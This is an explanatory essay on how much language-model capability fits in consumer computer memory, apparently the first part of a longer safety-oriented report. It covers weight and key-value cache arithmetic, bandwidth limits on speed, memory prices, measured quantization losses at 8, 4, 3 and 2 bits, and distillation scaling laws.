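# How much AI capability fits in a consumer computer's memory, and what follows for safety

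## What has to fit in memory for a language model to run?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one and adds it to the text. These computations use a fixed set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text. Small models have a few billion parameters, and the largest have trillions. After training, the parameters are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and a computer with enough memory to hold it can run the model.

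Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the file private and let customers use the model through a service. These closed models make up nearly all of the frontier, the most capable models at a given date. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish the file. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. How much that matters depends a good deal on where a copy can run. The largest open-weight models need data-centre hardware, but one that fits in a laptop's memory can run privately, without a cloud company.

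Two techniques help fit more ability into a small machine. Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits than the developer used in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025) defines distillation as training a smaller "student" model to replicate the behaviour of a larger "teacher". Both techniques lose some ability. Whether a model fits in memory can be worked out by hand with simple arithmetic.

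### The weights

The space that the weights take up follows from how many there are and how many bits each one gets:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

To find the gigabytes a model's weights need, multiply its parameters in billions by the bits per weight and divide by eight, since a byte is eight bits and a gigabyte is a billion bytes. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, a common format for a finished model. It needs 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits.

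Real 4-bit files are somewhat bigger than the formula predicts. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a survey of what the top MacBook could run between 2024 and 2026, lists the 4-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B at 15 GB, or about 4.4 bits per weight. Most of the extra space holds scale factors. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the usual formats divide the weights into small blocks and store a scale factor with each one, a number that stretches or shrinks those 16 values to suit the block's weights. One common layout stores a 16-bit scale for each block of 32 weights, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the 27-billion-parameter model to 15.2 GB. People who prepare these files also tend to leave a few sensitive layers at higher precision. The same survey lists Gemma 4 31B at 17 GB, where the formula gives 15.5, and gpt-oss-120B, which has 117 billion parameters, at 63 GB,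 where the formula gives 58.5. Adding a tenth to the formula's result gives a decent estimate of file size.

### The text

The weights take the same space whatever the model is doing. The key-value cache, the model's record of the text it has already processed, keeps growing. To choose the next token, each attention layer (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) compares the current token with every earlier one. For each earlier token it needs two lists of numbers: a key, against which it makes the comparison, and a value, which it passes on if the match is good. Computing all of these afresh at every step would be very wasteful, so the software keeps them in memory:

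bytes = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is for the key and the value. Heads are copies of the attention operation that run side by side, and the head dimension is the length of each list.

Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model from August 2026, is a good example because the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba publishes all the numbers. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and the other 48 keep a record of fixed size however long the text gets. There are 4 key-value heads with a dimension of 256. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, each token adds 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes to the cache. A text of 8,192 tokens, perhaps a dozen pages, needs 0.54 GB, which is little compared with the 15 GB of weights. At 262,144 tokens, the longest text the model handles without special settings, the cache reaches 17.2 GB and is larger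 than the weights. If all 64 layers used full attention, it would be 69 GB.

Long texts are common, because current models write a lot of reasoning before they answer. Qwen3.8 27B averages about 110,000 output tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' own set of tests, according to the firm's *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). Keeping all of those tokens in the cache takes 7.2 GB, which brings weights and cache together to about 22 GB. That fits on a 32 GB computer with its operating system running. At the full 262,144 tokens, weights and cache alone would need 32 GB, which would not fit on that computer without quantizing the cache as well.

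### Speed

A model that fits may still be too slow to be much use. To write one token, the computer has to bring every weight the token uses from memory to the processor. Modern chips do the arithmetic faster than memory can deliver the numbers, so for a single user the delivery sets the pace. (A data centre softens the problem by serving many customers with each pass through the weights. Someone at home has nobody to share the pass with.) This gives a ceiling:

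tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the rate at which data can be read from memory. Apple's M5 Max laptop chip has a bandwidth of 614 GB/s, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, so a 15 GB model that must be read in full for each token can produce at most about 41 tokens per second on it. On a cheaper machine with 170 GB/s, the maximum is about 11. A task that takes 110,000 tokens would therefore need at least about 45 minutes on the M5 Max and 2.7 hours on the cheaper machine.

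Real machines run slower than the formula's ceiling. In the same survey, a dense 70-billion-parameter model reads about 40 GB per token on the previous chip, the M4 Max, which has a bandwidth of 546 GB/s. The formula allows 13.7 tokens per second, and the survey reports 8 to 12. Longer texts slow the model further because the processor also has to read the cache. With Qwen3.8 27B at its full 262,144 tokens, the M5 Max ceiling drops from 41 to 19 tokens per second. In practice the slowdown seems to start earlier. The survey reports a fall of 30 to 50 percent past about 10,000 tokens on recent MacBooks, far more than bandwidth alone would predict for a model with such a small cache.

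Manufacturers' speed claims are often about processing the prompt rather than writing the answer. Apple (2026), for example, advertises "prompt processing" up to 4.8 times faster on its new M6 chip than on the M4. A computer can process many prompt tokens at once, so arithmetic speed is the limit at this stage, and better arithmetic units help a lot here but much less when the computer writes the answer.

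### Total and active parameters

Everything so far applies to a dense model such as Qwen3.8 27B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, large parts of the network are split into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, since the router might pick any expert for the next token. Its speed depends on its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token.

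*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that gpt-oss-120B runs at 40 to 60 tokens per second on the M4 Max, several times the speed of the 70-billion-parameter dense model, despite being much larger. It is faster because only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters are active for each token. The bandwidth formula would allow about 210 tokens per second, but with so little weight data to read, most of the time goes to work the formula leaves out, such as reading the cache, running the router and doing the arithmetic. The formula's ceiling is therefore only a rough guide to the speed of a mixture-of-experts model.

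Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November 2026, shows the same trade at a smaller scale. It has 26 billion parameters in total and 5.4 billion active, but according to Artificial Analysis the second number counts some weights more than once. Half of the model's 24 layers run three times for each token, and the distinct active weights come to only 3.1 billion. A processor that cannot keep the repeated layers in its cache has to fetch them again on every pass, so 5.4 billion is the safer number for estimating speed. At 4 bits, the processor then reads 2.7 GB per token, which limits the 170 GB/s machine to 63 tokens per second, compared with 11 for Qwen3.8 27B. The two models need almost the same amount of memory, 13 GB for Inkling 2 Mini and 13.5 GB for Qwen3.8 27B.

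This matters most for ordinary PCs. A typical desktop's main memory delivers about 90 GB/s, which limits a dense 27-billion-parameter model to about 6 tokens per second but would let Inkling 2 Mini generate up to 33.

### Three memory budgets

A memory budget is the amount of memory a model can use on a consumer machine. Three nominal sizes, 16 GB, 32 GB and 128 GB, cover most of what people can buy. If the whole system shares that memory, less is available to the model, because the operating system and a browser can easily take 4 GB or more. A separate graphics card has its own memory, and nearly all of it is available to the model.

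Apple's Mac mini with the M6 chip starts at $899 and has 16 GB of memory, with up to 170 GB/s of bandwidth. Some versions of NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5060 Ti graphics card also have 16 GB. Allowing for the memory the system itself uses, a 16 GB computer has room for roughly 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each.

The same Mac mini is available with up to 32 GB for more money. The version with the faster M5 Pro chip starts at $1,699 and is available with up to 64 GB, with a memory bandwidth of 307 GB/s. A model of 40 billion parameters takes about 22 GB at 4 bits, including scale factors, which leaves enough room on a 32 GB machine for the system and a cache of moderate length. Below, "consumer-size model" means an open-weight model of up to about 40 billion parameters.

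The 128 GB class costs several times as much. It includes NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, and the MacBook Pro with the M5 Max. A fully configured MacBook Pro cost $7,349 in March 2026, according to AppleInsider, and $10,149 by July, according to Sohail's *An M5 Max MacBook Pro Price Observer* (2026). That configuration includes 8 TB of storage and a special screen coating, so a plainer machine with 128 GB costs less. Apple also sells a desktop, the Mac Studio, with 512 GB from $22,299, of which $15,500 is for the memory option, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (2026). A private person could buy one, but few will at that price.

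These prices reflect a shortage. Memory makers have moved supply towards AI data centres, and one standard laptop memory chip reached $27.50 in October 2026, its nineteenth monthly record in a row and more than double its price a year earlier (Rojas 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). Other measures show a steeper rise. The laptop maker Schenker said laptop memory cost six times as much as a year before (Morales 2026, *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months*). Figures from the research firm Counterpoint show that worldwide revenue from this type of memory rose 369 percent in a year while shipments rose only about 4 percent, which implies that the average price reached about four and a half times its earlier level (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets*). Schenker expects the shortage to last through 2027.

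Memory in consumer computers is not about to grow much. The largest memory in a MacBook Pro has stayed at 128 GB since late 2023, and *RAM prices are crazy high* (James, 2026) finds that the shortage is keeping 8 GB laptops on sale. Better models that run at home in the next year or two will mostly have to fit in the amount of memory computers have now. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use more memory to run faster, are also worse value while memory is the expensive part.

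### Who owns such machines

The best public evidence on how much graphics memory people have comes from Valve's survey of users of Steam, its online games store. PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* reports that in July 2026, 25.9 percent of the surveyed machines had 16 GB of graphics memory and 25.32 percent had 8 GB. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about a quarter of these gamers could run a 16 GB model at the speed of a graphics card.

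That figure is probably too high. HotHardware notes that the most popular card with 16 GB, the RTX 5060 Ti, accounts for only 2.4 percent of machines, and some of those have the 8 GB version. The site suspects that the survey is counting memory that the graphics chip shares with the rest of the computer, or is misreading main memory as graphics memory. A language model can use shared memory, but it is slower and the system needs part of it.

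The figures for main memory are harder to misread. eTeknix reported that 16 GB was the most common amount early in 2026, found in 40.24 percent of surveyed PCs. Gamers buy better hardware than most people do, so the share among all computer owners is likely lower. Even so, 16 GB machines are plainly a mass-market product, while the price of a 128 GB machine suggests that its buyers are a small group of professionals and enthusiasts. New sales will not change this quickly. The market researcher TrendForce, cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026), put the fall in laptop shipments at 14 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and expected another 9 percent drop in the fourth.

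### Which models fit

MiniCPM5-15B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, suits a 16 GB computer. It has 15 billion total parameters and 2.77 billion active ones, according to a December 2026 article by Artificial Analysis. Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B each take up about 15 GB, including their scale factors. They might fit on a 16 GB graphics card if the text is short, but they belong with the models for 32 GB computers.

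Whether a model with around 300 billion parameters fits in 128 GB depends on how much its weights are compressed. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and would need 142 GB at 4 bits per weight. A version that stores most of its weights in about 2 bits, for an average of 2.3 bits per weight, fits because it takes only 80.8 GB. At the same average, GLM-5.3-Flash, a 321-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, would need about 91 GB.

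The largest open-weight models exceed all three memory budgets. noze's *GLM-5.3* lists Z.ai's full-size model at 753.3 billion parameters, which take up 377 GB at 4 bits each and 188 GB at 2 bits. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis notes that its weights already come in a 4-bit format, so the easy reductions in size have already been made. Even at 1 bit per weight, it would need 350 GB.

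The table gives the formula's result at exactly 4 bits. Real files run about a tenth larger, and the cache comes on top.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Weights at 4 bits (GB) | Smallest budget that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B | 15 | 2.77 | 7.5 | 16 GB |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 | 5.4 | 13 | 32 GB |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 | 27 | 13.5 | 32 GB |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 | 5.1 | 58.5 | 128 GB |
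| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 | 13 | 142 | 128 GB, only at about 2.3 bits |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 40 | 377 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 1,400 | None |

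## How much ability survives when the weights are stored in fewer bits?

Most people who run a model at home use a compressed copy. Ollama, a popular program for running models, downloads several common ones at about 4 bits per weight by default (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, *Saying, Not Knowing*, 2026). At 4 bits, models with more than about a billion parameters keep nearly all their measured ability. The losses are clear at 3 bits, and at 2 bits they range from slight to total, depending on the model and who compressed it.

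### Rounding a group of weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse grid. In each group of weights that shares a scale factor, often 32 or 128 of them, the software finds the smallest and the largest weight and spreads the available values evenly between them. With b bits there are 2^b values, so the gap between neighbouring values is

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2^b − 1)

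The file stores this step, which is the group's scale factor, along with the smallest weight. For each weight it stores only a whole number, which counts the steps up from the smallest. To run the model, the computer multiplies that number by the step and adds the smallest weight back. (Simpler formats centre the grid on zero and store only the step.)

If eight weights range from −0.30 to 0.45, four bits divide that range into 15 steps, each 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05 wide. The last column of the table shows the same example with the final weight changed from 0.45 to 4.20.

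| Original weight | Stored number | Restored weight | Restored weight if the last were 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| −0.17 | 3 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| −0.06 | 5 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.09 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.21 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.33 | 13 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 4.20 |

In the ordinary group, the average error is about 0.011. The single outlier increases the step to 0.30 and the average error to 0.053, nearly five times as much. The seven normal weights now share three values, and three weights that used to differ all become zero. With smaller groups, an outlier affects fewer weights, but more scale factors are needed.

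Removing bits makes the grid coarser for every group of weights. Each group's range has 15 steps at 4 bits, 7 at 3 bits and 3 at 2 bits, so the steps at 2 bits are five times as large as at 4 bits.

Outliers can make a compressed model lose most of its ability. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of compressing the key-value cache of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to 4 bits. One method rounded the keys and values after the model had added some very large constants to them, and the average score on five benchmarks fell from 63.3 to 6.3. The other method rounded them before that addition, and the score fell by only 1.7 points.

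### Better rounding

Rounding each weight to the nearest available value keeps the weights close to the originals, but the goal is to preserve each layer's output, which also depends on its inputs. Two widely used methods therefore run sample text through the model first. One of them, GPTQ, rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns not yet rounded to cancel as much of the output error as possible. For example, if two inputs usually rise together and rounding has raised the first one's weight by 0.02, lowering the second one's weight by 0.02 roughly restores the output.

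AWQ identifies the weights that multiply large inputs, because errors in those weights do the most harm. It scales them up before rounding and scales the matching inputs down by the same factor. This keeps the product the same while reducing the rounding error on the important weights. In 4-bit tests by Liu and colleagues, each method beat the other on two of four model sizes. They recommend AWQ because it is faster to apply and depends less on the choice of sample text.

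A developer with more computing power can train the model to adapt to the rounding. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, using models of up to 8 billion parameters from the fully open Apertus family. At every training step, their software rounded the weights, compared the rounded model's predictions with those of the uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model, and updated the underlying full-precision weights to bring the two closer. This took about 100 million tokens, compared with the trillions used in ordinary training. With the weights also rescaled beforehand, the compressed models kept 90 to 104 percent of the uncompressed models' accuracy on four fairly easy short-answer benchmarks. The experiments went down to 2 bits, but the released files go no lower than 3.

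Some models have no larger version. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 weights shares one scale, so the standard download loses nothing relative to the version tested in benchmarks. Other models can lose ability in the same format. When Liu and colleagues converted an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model to MXFP4 after training, its average score fell by 12.2 points. They also rounded the cache and the numbers passed between layers, which is harsher than what most home users do.

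### DeepSeek V4 Flash at 2.4 bits

DeepSeek V4 Flash also comes largely in MXFP4. Its official files take up 156.4 GB, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models. To fit this 284-billion-parameter model into a 128 GB machine, the programmer antirez gave different parts of it different numbers of bits, a method called mixed precision. The routed experts, which make up 96 percent of the model, get between 2 and 2.6 bits per weight. The attention layers, the output layer and the shared experts that process every token get 8 bits, and a few small but sensitive parts, such as the router, get 16 or 32. This makes sense because damage to a routed expert affects only the tokens sent to it, while damage to an attention layer affects every token.

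*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives the size of the result as 80.8 GB, in binary gigabytes of 2^30 bytes. The page *DeepSeek V4 Flash DS4 GGUF* on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists 86,720,111,488 bytes. That is 86.7 GB in the decimal units used by the weight formula, which gives an average of 2.4 bits per weight, rather than the 2.3 obtained by using 80.8.

Unsloth compared this file with the official weights. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose from 4.53 to 6.08. The compressed model's most probable next token matched the original's 78 percent of the time. In a separate comparison on Hugging Face's *deepseek v4 gguf*, the compressed model matched the first token of 63 out of 100 official continuations, and its text stayed identical to the official text for about six tokens on average.

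These are big changes, but they don't translate directly into wrong answers, because a different token is often just as good. Unsloth also has an interest in the comparison because it publishes rival files. Using more memory helps only a little. A version with 4-bit experts in six of the 43 layers takes 97.6 GB and matches the original 80 percent of the time.

Converting the official weights can damage the model even when it saves no space. One 4-bit conversion in Unsloth's comparison is 164.6 GB, larger than the official release, yet its output differs from the release's on 6 percent of tokens because the conversion rounds the expert weights to a different set of values from the one used in training.

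### A formula for the damage

In 2024 researchers tried to predict such losses from a model's size and training. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters, and compressed each to several bit widths. They measured loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. For a model compressed after training, they found

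added loss = C × (D^0.51 ÷ N^0.34) × e^(−P ÷ 0.59)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the bits per weight after compression and C a constant. Each bit removed multiplies the added loss by about 5.4. Ten times as many parameters cut it by more than half, while ten times as much training data multiplies it by 3.2. They suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more.

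This led to the odd prediction that, past a certain point, extra training makes the compressed model worse. More training data improves a model by less and less, while the damage from later compression keeps growing. Kumar and colleagues calculated that for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, the effect would become noticeable at about 5 bits and dominate below that. This would hurt consumer-size models, which developers train far past that ratio. Qwen3 4B, for instance, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or 9,000 per parameter.

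Real models have held up better than that. Singh and colleagues found no significant loss in the standard 4-bit file of Qwen3 4B on a test of rare words. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) offers an explanation, based on compressing hundreds of intermediate versions of six open model families, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the error from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly flat for trillions of tokens and rose sharply only near the end of training, when the developers reduced the learning rate, the size of each update to the weights.

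They then trained their own 160-million-parameter models on between 10 and 100 billion tokens. Once the learning rate had fallen, all of them had similar rounding errors. When they repeated the experiment by Kumar and colleagues with a different learning-rate schedule, the penalty for training on more data grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and disappeared in a 160-million-parameter one. They hypothesize that small updates late in training move the weights to a point where slight changes raise the loss steeply.

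I think the effects of bit width and model size have held up, but much of the apparent effect of training data came from the learning rate. The amount of data may still matter in itself, since Kumar and colleagues still found the effect when they tried another learning-rate schedule on their smallest model. The role of the learning rate matters because developers control it. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reduced rounding damage by using larger learning rates and by averaging several versions of the weights, so training on a lot of data need not make a model hard to compress.

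### Measured losses at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Public leaderboards usually test the uncompressed model, so they provide little evidence of how much ability a compressed copy keeps. The survey *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* uses scores from full-precision versions running in data centres. It suggests subtracting 1 to 3 points for a 4-bit copy, but gives no data to support that estimate.

Liu and colleagues tested models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, on three sets of mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and a set of programming tasks. The table gives the average score over the five sets, using the best compression method for each entry. In the 8-bit column, the weights, cache and intermediate numbers are all at 8 bits, while in the 4-bit and 3-bit columns only the weights are compressed.

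| Parameters (billions) | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 38.1 |
| 7 | 63.3 | 64.2 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| 14 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 32 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 71.3 |

Storing the weights in 8 bits causes no measurable loss. The small gains in the 8-bit column are noise, inflated by picking the best method each time. At 4 bits, the losses are at most 1.6 points. At 3 bits, the smallest model loses more than a fifth of its score, and the larger ones lose between 2.8 and 4.5 points.

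Newer models may lose more at 3 bits than the table shows, because many of them rely heavily on reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning instead of from a larger model's outputs, lost 15 points on competition mathematics at 3 bits, compared with 10 for the 32-billion-parameter model in the table. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one pair of models and 120 problems.

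For 2 bits the best evidence here is about vocabulary. Singh and colleagues took 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, in the ready-made compressed files that people actually download, and asked each to define 429 rare English words. The standard 4-bit file showed no significant loss for any model with at least a billion parameters. The smallest files, at about 2.6 bits per weight, were a mixed bag:

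- Three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters stopped working, and one of them produced only digits and fragments of text.
- All seven models below 2 billion parameters lost between 20 and 67 percent of the definitions they had got right before.
- Of the other sixteen, one lost 43 percent and the rest lost 14 percent or less.

The loss also depended on who made the compressed file. One 2.6-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B lost 61 percent of its definitions, and another lost 44 percent. *Saying, Not Knowing* cites a study of 293 compressed versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, in which models below about 2 billion parameters also collapsed at 2 bits. Models with at least 4 billion parameters could keep their memorization scores if the compression settings were good.

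Perplexity is a poor guide to which models keep their abilities when stored in fewer bits. At 2.6 bits, it rose by 45 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and by 48 percent in a 1-billion-parameter Granite model, but Qwen lost 4 percent of its definitions while Granite lost 44 percent. So we can't tell from the 34 percent rise in DeepSeek V4 Flash's perplexity how much knowledge the laptop version has lost. The model's size is a reason for optimism, but somebody would have to test it on actual tasks.

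### What fails first

A compressed model can seem fine in casual use and still have large gaps. When compressed to 2.6 bits per weight, the Granite model lost 44 percent of its definitions of rare words but only 12 percent of its definitions of common ones. It could define "dirge" before compression. Afterward it answered that "dirge" was not an English word, and when prompted to use it in a sentence, it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

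Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found the same pattern in facts. They damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways, including GPTQ at 4 bits and below, and tested them on 16 short-answer tasks. Among facts that the intact model got right, those with rare answers disappeared first under every kind of damage. For capital cities, how well a fact survived had a correlation of 0.42 with how often the country and capital appear together in a large sample of training text. Much of what would make a model useful for misuse is uncommon, specialised knowledge, so a general benchmark could understate what compression removes.

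Storing weights in fewer bits hurts mathematical ability more on harder problems. In the same experiments, each extra number in an addition problem made the answer more likely to go wrong at lower precision. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale when they cut a 32-billion-parameter model's weights, cache and intermediate numbers to 4 bits. The model lost 4.2 points on competition problems, 1.4 on a mixed set and nothing on primary-school arithmetic.

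The evidence that mathematics as a whole is more fragile than knowledge is weaker than some studies suggest, because they often compare written answers in mathematics with multiple-choice answers in knowledge tests, where guessing raises the score. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings to allow for this, and in nine of them the gap shrank, vanished or reversed. The finding that hard mathematics fails before easy mathematics held up. There is also little reason to rely on a general order in which abilities fail. With GPTQ, the order in which tasks failed was fairly consistent within a model but had almost no correlation between models, and long answers did not reliably follow the pattern for short ones.

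The evidence is less direct for agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools. A tool call has to follow an exact format, and format errors appear early. In Wang and Bagci's models, 68 percent of the function-calling errors that damage caused were format errors, and about three quarters of those had the right function and inputs. Software that forces the output into a valid format should be able to fix many of them.

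Errors in judgement would be harder to fix, and small ones add up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake in 61 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, that falls to 36 percent. These figures are only an illustration, since real agents can notice and correct mistakes, but a loss too small to see on a short benchmark could matter in a long task.

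Compression may also do more harm on long texts. Liu and colleagues found that compressed models gained less from extra reasoning than uncompressed ones, and they suspect that rounding errors accumulate along the text. But compressing only the cache to 4 bits barely reduced the performance of their 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, even on problems with answers of more than 10,000 tokens. For Qwen3.8 27B at its maximum text length, 4-bit compression would shrink the cache from 17.2 GB to about 4.3 GB, plus scale factors. They did not test long documents as input, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

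### A larger model or more bits?

A model with 14 billion parameters at 8 bits needs 14 GB, as does one with 28 billion at 4 bits or 56 billion at 2 bits. The best choice is usually the largest model that fits at about 4 bits.

The formula from Kumar and colleagues suggests why. In their fit, doubling the number of parameters cuts the part of the loss that depends on model size by 29 percent. Going from 8 bits to 4 frees enough memory for that doubling and adds little loss from rounding. Going from 4 bits to 2 frees enough for another doubling but multiplies the rounding loss by more than 20, even after allowing for the larger model's greater resistance to rounding. The exact numbers come from tiny models and, as the researchers warn, won't carry over to larger ones, but the shape of the trade-off should.

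The benchmark results agree. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits scores 70.3 and a 7-billion one at 8 bits scores 64.2, and both need about 7 GB. Going down to 3 bits to fit a larger model no longer helps. The 32-billion-parameter model at 3 bits needs 12 GB and scores 71.3, while a 24-billion one at 4 bits would need the same memory and score about 72, estimated from a straight line between the 14- and 32-billion results at 4 bits. Even 3-bit models do much better than uncompressed models that take up the same memory. On programming tasks, two 32-billion-parameter models at 3 bits beat a 7-billion one at 16 bits by around 17 points, with each model using 14.5 GB. Panferov and colleagues also found that a 16-bit model was almost never the best choice for its size.

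At 2 bits, the case for choosing a larger model over a smaller one stored at more bits weakens, at least among small models. In the rare-word test, Qwen2.5 7B at 2.6 bits defined 87 percent of the words, the same as the 1.5-billion-parameter version at 16 bits, which needs slightly more memory. But the 3-billion version defined 89 percent at full precision and showed no significant loss at 4 bits, where it needs less memory than either. The test can't show the full advantage of a larger model, since even the best models score little above 90 percent and knowing rare words is only one ability.

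It is still unclear whether a heavily compressed model with hundreds of billions of parameters outperforms a smaller model stored at more bits. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that, uncompressed, the April 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 47 on Artificial Analysis' index and Qwen3.6 27B scores 46. The DeepSeek model needs 86.7 GB at 2.4 bits, while the Qwen model needs 27 GB at 8 bits and should lose almost nothing at that precision. If compression lowers DeepSeek's score by more than about a point, it would score below Qwen while using three times the memory. DeepSeek's July update is much stronger, scoring 82.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where the April version scored 61.8. That improvement could easily put DeepSeek ahead again. How recently a model was trained can matter more than its size or how many bits its weights are stored in. For example,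 gpt-oss-120B, from 2025, takes 63 GB and scores 33 on Artificial Analysis' index, 13 points below the Qwen model, which fits in 15 GB at 4 bits.

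## How much of a large model's ability can a small one hold?

Compression can only preserve the ability a model gained in training, and much of the training of small models now starts from a larger model, through distillation. Distillation passes on skills such as mathematics and programming very well, but a small student model learns far less of its teacher's factual knowledge, because every fact takes up room in the weights. Small models make up part of the difference by reasoning for longer and looking things up.

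### Learning from a teacher

In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of a text and learns only which token actually came next. Logit distillation gives the student more to learn from. At every position, the student tries to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to all possible next tokens. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes these probabilities.) The loss at one position is

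loss = −Σ p_T(a) × ln p_S(a)

where p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token a, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2, while the student gives them 50, 40 and 10. The student's loss is 0.74, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.38 if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. Ordinary training on this sentence would teach the student only that the answer is Canberra, while the teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

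Logit distillation requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a lot of storage. To distill the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, Panferov and colleagues ran it over 1.7 trillion tokens of text and saved its 256 highest probabilities at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens. The compressed data filled 1.5 million gigabytes.

Reasoning distillation is much simpler. The teacher writes out solutions to many problems, the developer throws away the bad ones, and the student trains on the rest as ordinary text. This needs only the teacher's written output, so it also works with a closed model. Its weakness is that the student trains only on the teacher's text, so it gets little practice at recovering from mistakes the teacher would not have made.

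On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write its own attempts, which the teacher then grades token by token:

penalty = ln p_S(a) − ln p_T(a)

Suppose the student writes a token to which it assigned a probability of 50 percent. If the teacher assigns that token 40 percent, the penalty is 0.2. If the teacher assigns it 1 percent, the penalty is 3.9. Averaged over many attempts, these penalties indicate which of the student's steps went wrong. Reinforcement learning usually provides much less information, often a single reward for whether the final answer was right.

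### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

The most thorough study of logit distillation comes from Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that a formula could predict the student's loss on ordinary text to within about 1 percent:

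L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L*))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and L* is the loss the student would have reached on those tokens without a teacher. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The teacher's size and training data do not appear because they affect the student's loss only through the teacher's.

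The long product after the plus sign measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. Its last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, and its other two factors grow as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Past some point the increase outweighs the decrease, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In the experiments, the difference between the teacher's predictions and the student's grew steadily as the teacher improved, which suggests that strong teachers make distinctions a weak student cannot learn. The gap depends on how well each model learns, not just on its size, so a small student that trains for longer can benefit from a stronger teacher.

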